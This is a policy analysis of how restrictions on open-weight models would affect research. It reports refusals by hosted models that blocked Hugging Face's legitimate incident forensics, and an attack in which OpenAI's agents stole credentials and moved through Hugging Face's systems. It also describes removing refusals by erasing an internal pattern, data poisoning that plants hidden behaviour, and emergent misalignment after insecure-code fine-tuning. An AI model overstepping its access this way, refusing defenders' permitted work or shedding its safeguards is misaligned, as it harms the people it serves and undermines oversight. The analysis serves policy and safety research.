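Research on a model's internal workings is the clearest case of work that needs access to the weights. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion weights. They compared the numbers each model computed internally for harmful and harmless requests, and found one pattern that distinguished the two. Erasing the pattern largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This helped to explain why refusals are so easy to remove, but it also gave people a simple way to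 remove them. Users call the technique "abliteration", and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* lists it among the risks of open-weight models.

Some fine-tuning experiments can begin on a hosted service. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune its closed model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious or otherwise worrying answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. The service didn't let the researchers look inside the model to find out why. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in small open-weight models. They found that removing an internal pattern taken from one misbehaving model greatly reduced bad behaviour in others, including some trained on different data.

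Research on safeguards depends heavily on access to model weights, because testing whether a safeguard would survive an attack means attacking the model as an attacker would. For that reason, Hossain and colleagues needed the weights of all 21 models they compared. Researchers who look for hidden behaviour also need to study a model's internal activity. Anthropic and UK AISI have shown that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant such behaviour, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

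Published weights also make exact replication possible, because they stay the same once downloaded. A provider can change or retire a hosted model, and then nobody can repeat an experiment on it. This matters for contentious findings. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote less secure code when the prompt said that the user worked for the US government. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, presents this as a reason to avoid Chinese models. Sceptics can run the same prompts on one of the three, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, because its weights are public.

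A hosted service is enough for much research on a model's outward behaviour, such as how often it refuses or how far it gets in a simulated attack. Some services also report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, or let customers fine-tune a copy that stays on the provider's servers. But the provider decides which experiments to allow, and may block those that look like misuse, including many that safety researchers want to run. Researchers also have to send the provider their data, which they may not be allowed to do with medical records or evidence from a cyberattack.

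### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff encountered both the refusals and the problem of sensitive data while investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software. The agents then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

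They left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from the log, which took hours instead of the usual days. Its staff first tried leading models through commercial services, but the work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face said "refused a large part of that work".

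The company therefore ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company.

A closed developer could deal with the refusals without publishing weights, by checking who its customers are and relaxing the safeguards for known defenders. Defenders would find it harder to avoid sending the evidence to an outside company, since a closed model normally runs on the provider's computers. The case for open weights is therefore stronger on confidentiality than on refusals. GLM-5.2's helpfulness also carried a risk, since CAISI's tests suggest it would have helped many attackers just as much.

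David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, concluded from the case that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That argument is weak if the American models are better at those tasks, because removing their limits would help attackers do more than they can with the Chinese ones. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. It said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This restraint is more convincing because the company makes its living from open models.

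### The industry letter and its critics

Hugging Face also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter that NVIDIA, Microsoft and others published during the dispute over K3. The letter's best argument is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. The Hugging Face investigation supports this. The letter adds that if a few companies control all such models, a failure at one of them affects everyone who depends on it, and outsiders may be unable to see the failure coming. The June order that cut most of the world off from Fable for nearly three weeks supports this second point.

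The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control. They propose letting many people test models and develop safeguards, and basing protections on demonstrated harm. They also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. Researchers would benefit from this support under almost any release policy.

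About 270 organisations have now signed, and many of them profit from open models. NVIDIA and AMD sell the chips, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out the computers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI charge customers for running models that other companies trained. But the list also includes EleutherAI, where several of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers work, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal mechanisms. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which have both investigated hackers who used DeepSeek's models, also signed, so at least some signatories are familiar with the risks.

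Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar case from outside the industry, warning that American rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries.

#### Where the letter is weak

The letter's comparison of open weights to open-source software doesn't hold up well. Public code has often proved more secure than secret code, but a programmer can read a faulty line of code and correct it, and nobody can read a model's weights in that way. The Centre for Future Generations adds that public review generally makes ordinary software safer, while publishing weights lets people remove a model's safeguards.

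In Anthropic's reply to the letter, Dario Amodei disputed the claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which may make open-weight models safer.

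Amodei is right that the answer could differ between fields. A rule that applies only after harm has been demonstrated is also a poor fit for a release that nobody can reverse.

Still, the two sides are closer than they seemed during the argument in July. Neither wants a ban on open weights, and both want models tested. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions" but don't explain what evidence would justify one. Amodei would make the tests mandatory for the most capable models, and he welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Tests on those terms would be a very small burden for most researchers.

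### Who a size limit would affect

Many researchers could not run the largest open-weight models even without a restriction. At four bits per weight, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A laboratory would need at least 18 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). The table shows the same calculation for smaller models.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits per weight | 80 GB accelerators needed |
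|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 6.9 billion | 3.5 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview | 285 billion | 143 GB | 2 |
| A model at China's proposed size limit | 2 trillion | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These figures are minimums. In practice, K3 took up 1.64 terabytes, which would require 21 such accelerators, and full fine-tuning would require more than 80 by the vendor's rule of thumb.

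A limit at 2 trillion weights would not affect most academic work. The largest model Arditi and colleagues studied is less than a twentieth of that size, and the largest protein model Maiwald and colleagues trained has only 3 billion weights. The limit would most hurt researchers who study what only the strongest models can do, and they are probably a small minority.

#### Distilled models

That estimate assumes that smaller models stay outside the rule. Developers make many good small models by distilling large ones. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion weights, made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers.

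A developer that withheld its largest model could still publish small versions like these. Outsiders making their own would have to train them on answers from the developer's hosted service, which the terms of service often forbid. Lawmakers might also extend the limit to anything distilled from a restricted model, to stop developers from evading it, and the rule would then affect researchers with a single accelerator.

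#### Shared computers

Counting the laboratories that own 18 accelerators also leaves out those that rent or share them. At $3 an hour each, renting 18 for a week would cost about $9,000, which many research grants could cover. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US-government-funded project at Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models and lets researchers elsewhere study their internal numbers remotely. If a rule kept a model from a host like this, every group that relied on the host would lose access to that model.

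A capability threshold could eventually affect far more academics than a size limit. If small open models reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology, as Wallace and colleagues expected they could, a rule based on that threshold would cover models that almost any computer science department can run.

### Ways to keep access

Several measures could preserve research under a restriction. The table shows what each would still allow.

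| Measure | Studying and altering the model | Exact replication | Confidential data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption below a threshold | Yes, for exempt models | Yes | Yes |
| Structured access | As far as the host allows | If the host keeps old versions | Only if the host may hold the data |
| Delayed release | Yes, after the wait | Yes, after the wait | Yes, after the wait |
| Legal protection for testing | Mostly tests of outward behaviour | No | No |
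| Public computing | Yes, if the weights are available | Yes, if the host keeps them | Only if the host may hold the data |
| Scheduled American releases | Yes, for the released models | Yes | Yes |

An exemption for models below a capability threshold would do the most good for the least trouble, because researchers would not have to apply to anyone. But results from small models may not hold for large ones. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring leading laboratories to publish small "analog" versions of their closed models after a delay, and argues that findings carry over reliably between sizes. That is plausible for some research on internal mechanisms, since Arditi and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in models of very different sizes. It is less plausible for safeguards, because filtering training data has given different results at different model sizes.

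#### Access under supervision

Structured access is the best option for models above the threshold. It lets vetted people study or alter a model under set conditions while its weights stay unpublished. A researcher would send code to a host, which would run it on the model and return the results. The host could also limit how much data each project takes out. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying a model of K3's size would take nearly four years.

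A university consortium or a government institute could act as host. The developer should not, because it has an obvious reason to turn away critics. Public money for computing would be well spent on hosting, since computing alone does little for a researcher who wants to study a model that nobody is allowed to share.

However, structured access would not have helped Hugging Face much, because the company would still have had to send its evidence elsewhere and might have had to wait for approval.

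#### Waiting for the weights

Delaying a release postpones every use of the weights but prevents none. SmarterX describes a proposal from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, for a staged release that starts with a monitored service. A few months' wait is a minor problem for research on internal mechanisms but a bigger one for people who have to respond to current attacks. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, a month before Hugging Face needed it, so a six-month delay would have left Hugging Face with an older model.

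#### Protection for testers

Researchers who test hosted models can lose their accounts or face legal threats for doing what an attacker would do. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to punish good-faith safety research in these ways. Such a promise would put little burden on developers and make hosted models easier to study, but it wouldn't give researchers the weights.

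Legal protection would matter more if lawmakers banned removing safeguards from open-weight models. Without an exemption for testers, such a ban would stop worst-case testing.

#### Releases in exchange for antitrust relief

The Manhattan Institute proposes antitrust protection for American laboratories that cooperate with each other, if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories want to cooperate against security threats and distillation, but they worry that doing so with competitors could break antitrust law. According to a 2024 analysis cited by Just Security, their lawyers were unlikely to allow significant cooperation without guidance or legal protection.

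This would help researchers plan, since American companies now publish weights irregularly. It would also preserve every research use of the models they published. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, because a model has to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developer's intellectual property.

The trade has two drawbacks. A schedule would pressure the evaluators to pass a model on time. And a laboratory that did not want to publish weights might give up the antitrust protection and the cooperation on safety that the protection allows. That cooperation is valuable enough for the government to permit it without asking for anything in return. The government could then subsidize open releases directly, for example with public computing power.

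### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Researchers outside China can also lose access because of a decision in Beijing. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5 per cent, according to the Manhattan Institute. Chinese developers also tend to put fewer restrictions on their models. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81 per cent of Chinese releases had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American ones.

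Governments depend on open-weight models too. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* discusses an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from existing open weights, 17 train from scratch and four do both.

Some of this dependence is easy to miss. Rakuten AI 3.0 was Japan's largest model when it came out in March, and the government had helped pay for it. People who read its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

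CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October 2026, considers what China's draft export controls could mean for countries that want their own AI. It describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. Thorbecke thinks a cut-off would be even more devastating for foreign start-ups and research institutions than for China's own AI industry. Researchers could continue experiments on models they had already downloaded, but those who study the safety of the newest models would soon be working on old ones.

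American policy can also reduce the supply of open models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. The article also suggests Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind the best American ones. Slower progress in open models gives defenders more time but leaves researchers with weaker models to study.

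Congress has begun to look for a domestic replacement for Chinese open-weight models. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and a partner committee found in a November report that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, which would serve researchers better than promotion alone.

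American models would still leave other countries dependent on foreign developers. The Centre for Future Generations warns Europeans that adopting Chinese models uncritically replaces one dependency with another. Switching back to American models would do the same. The direction of dependence has already changed once, since many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI.

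Researchers are best protected against losing access if they have several suppliers and their own copies of the models they use. Libraries or universities could store those copies cheaply, since an ordinary hard disk can hold a model as large as K3.
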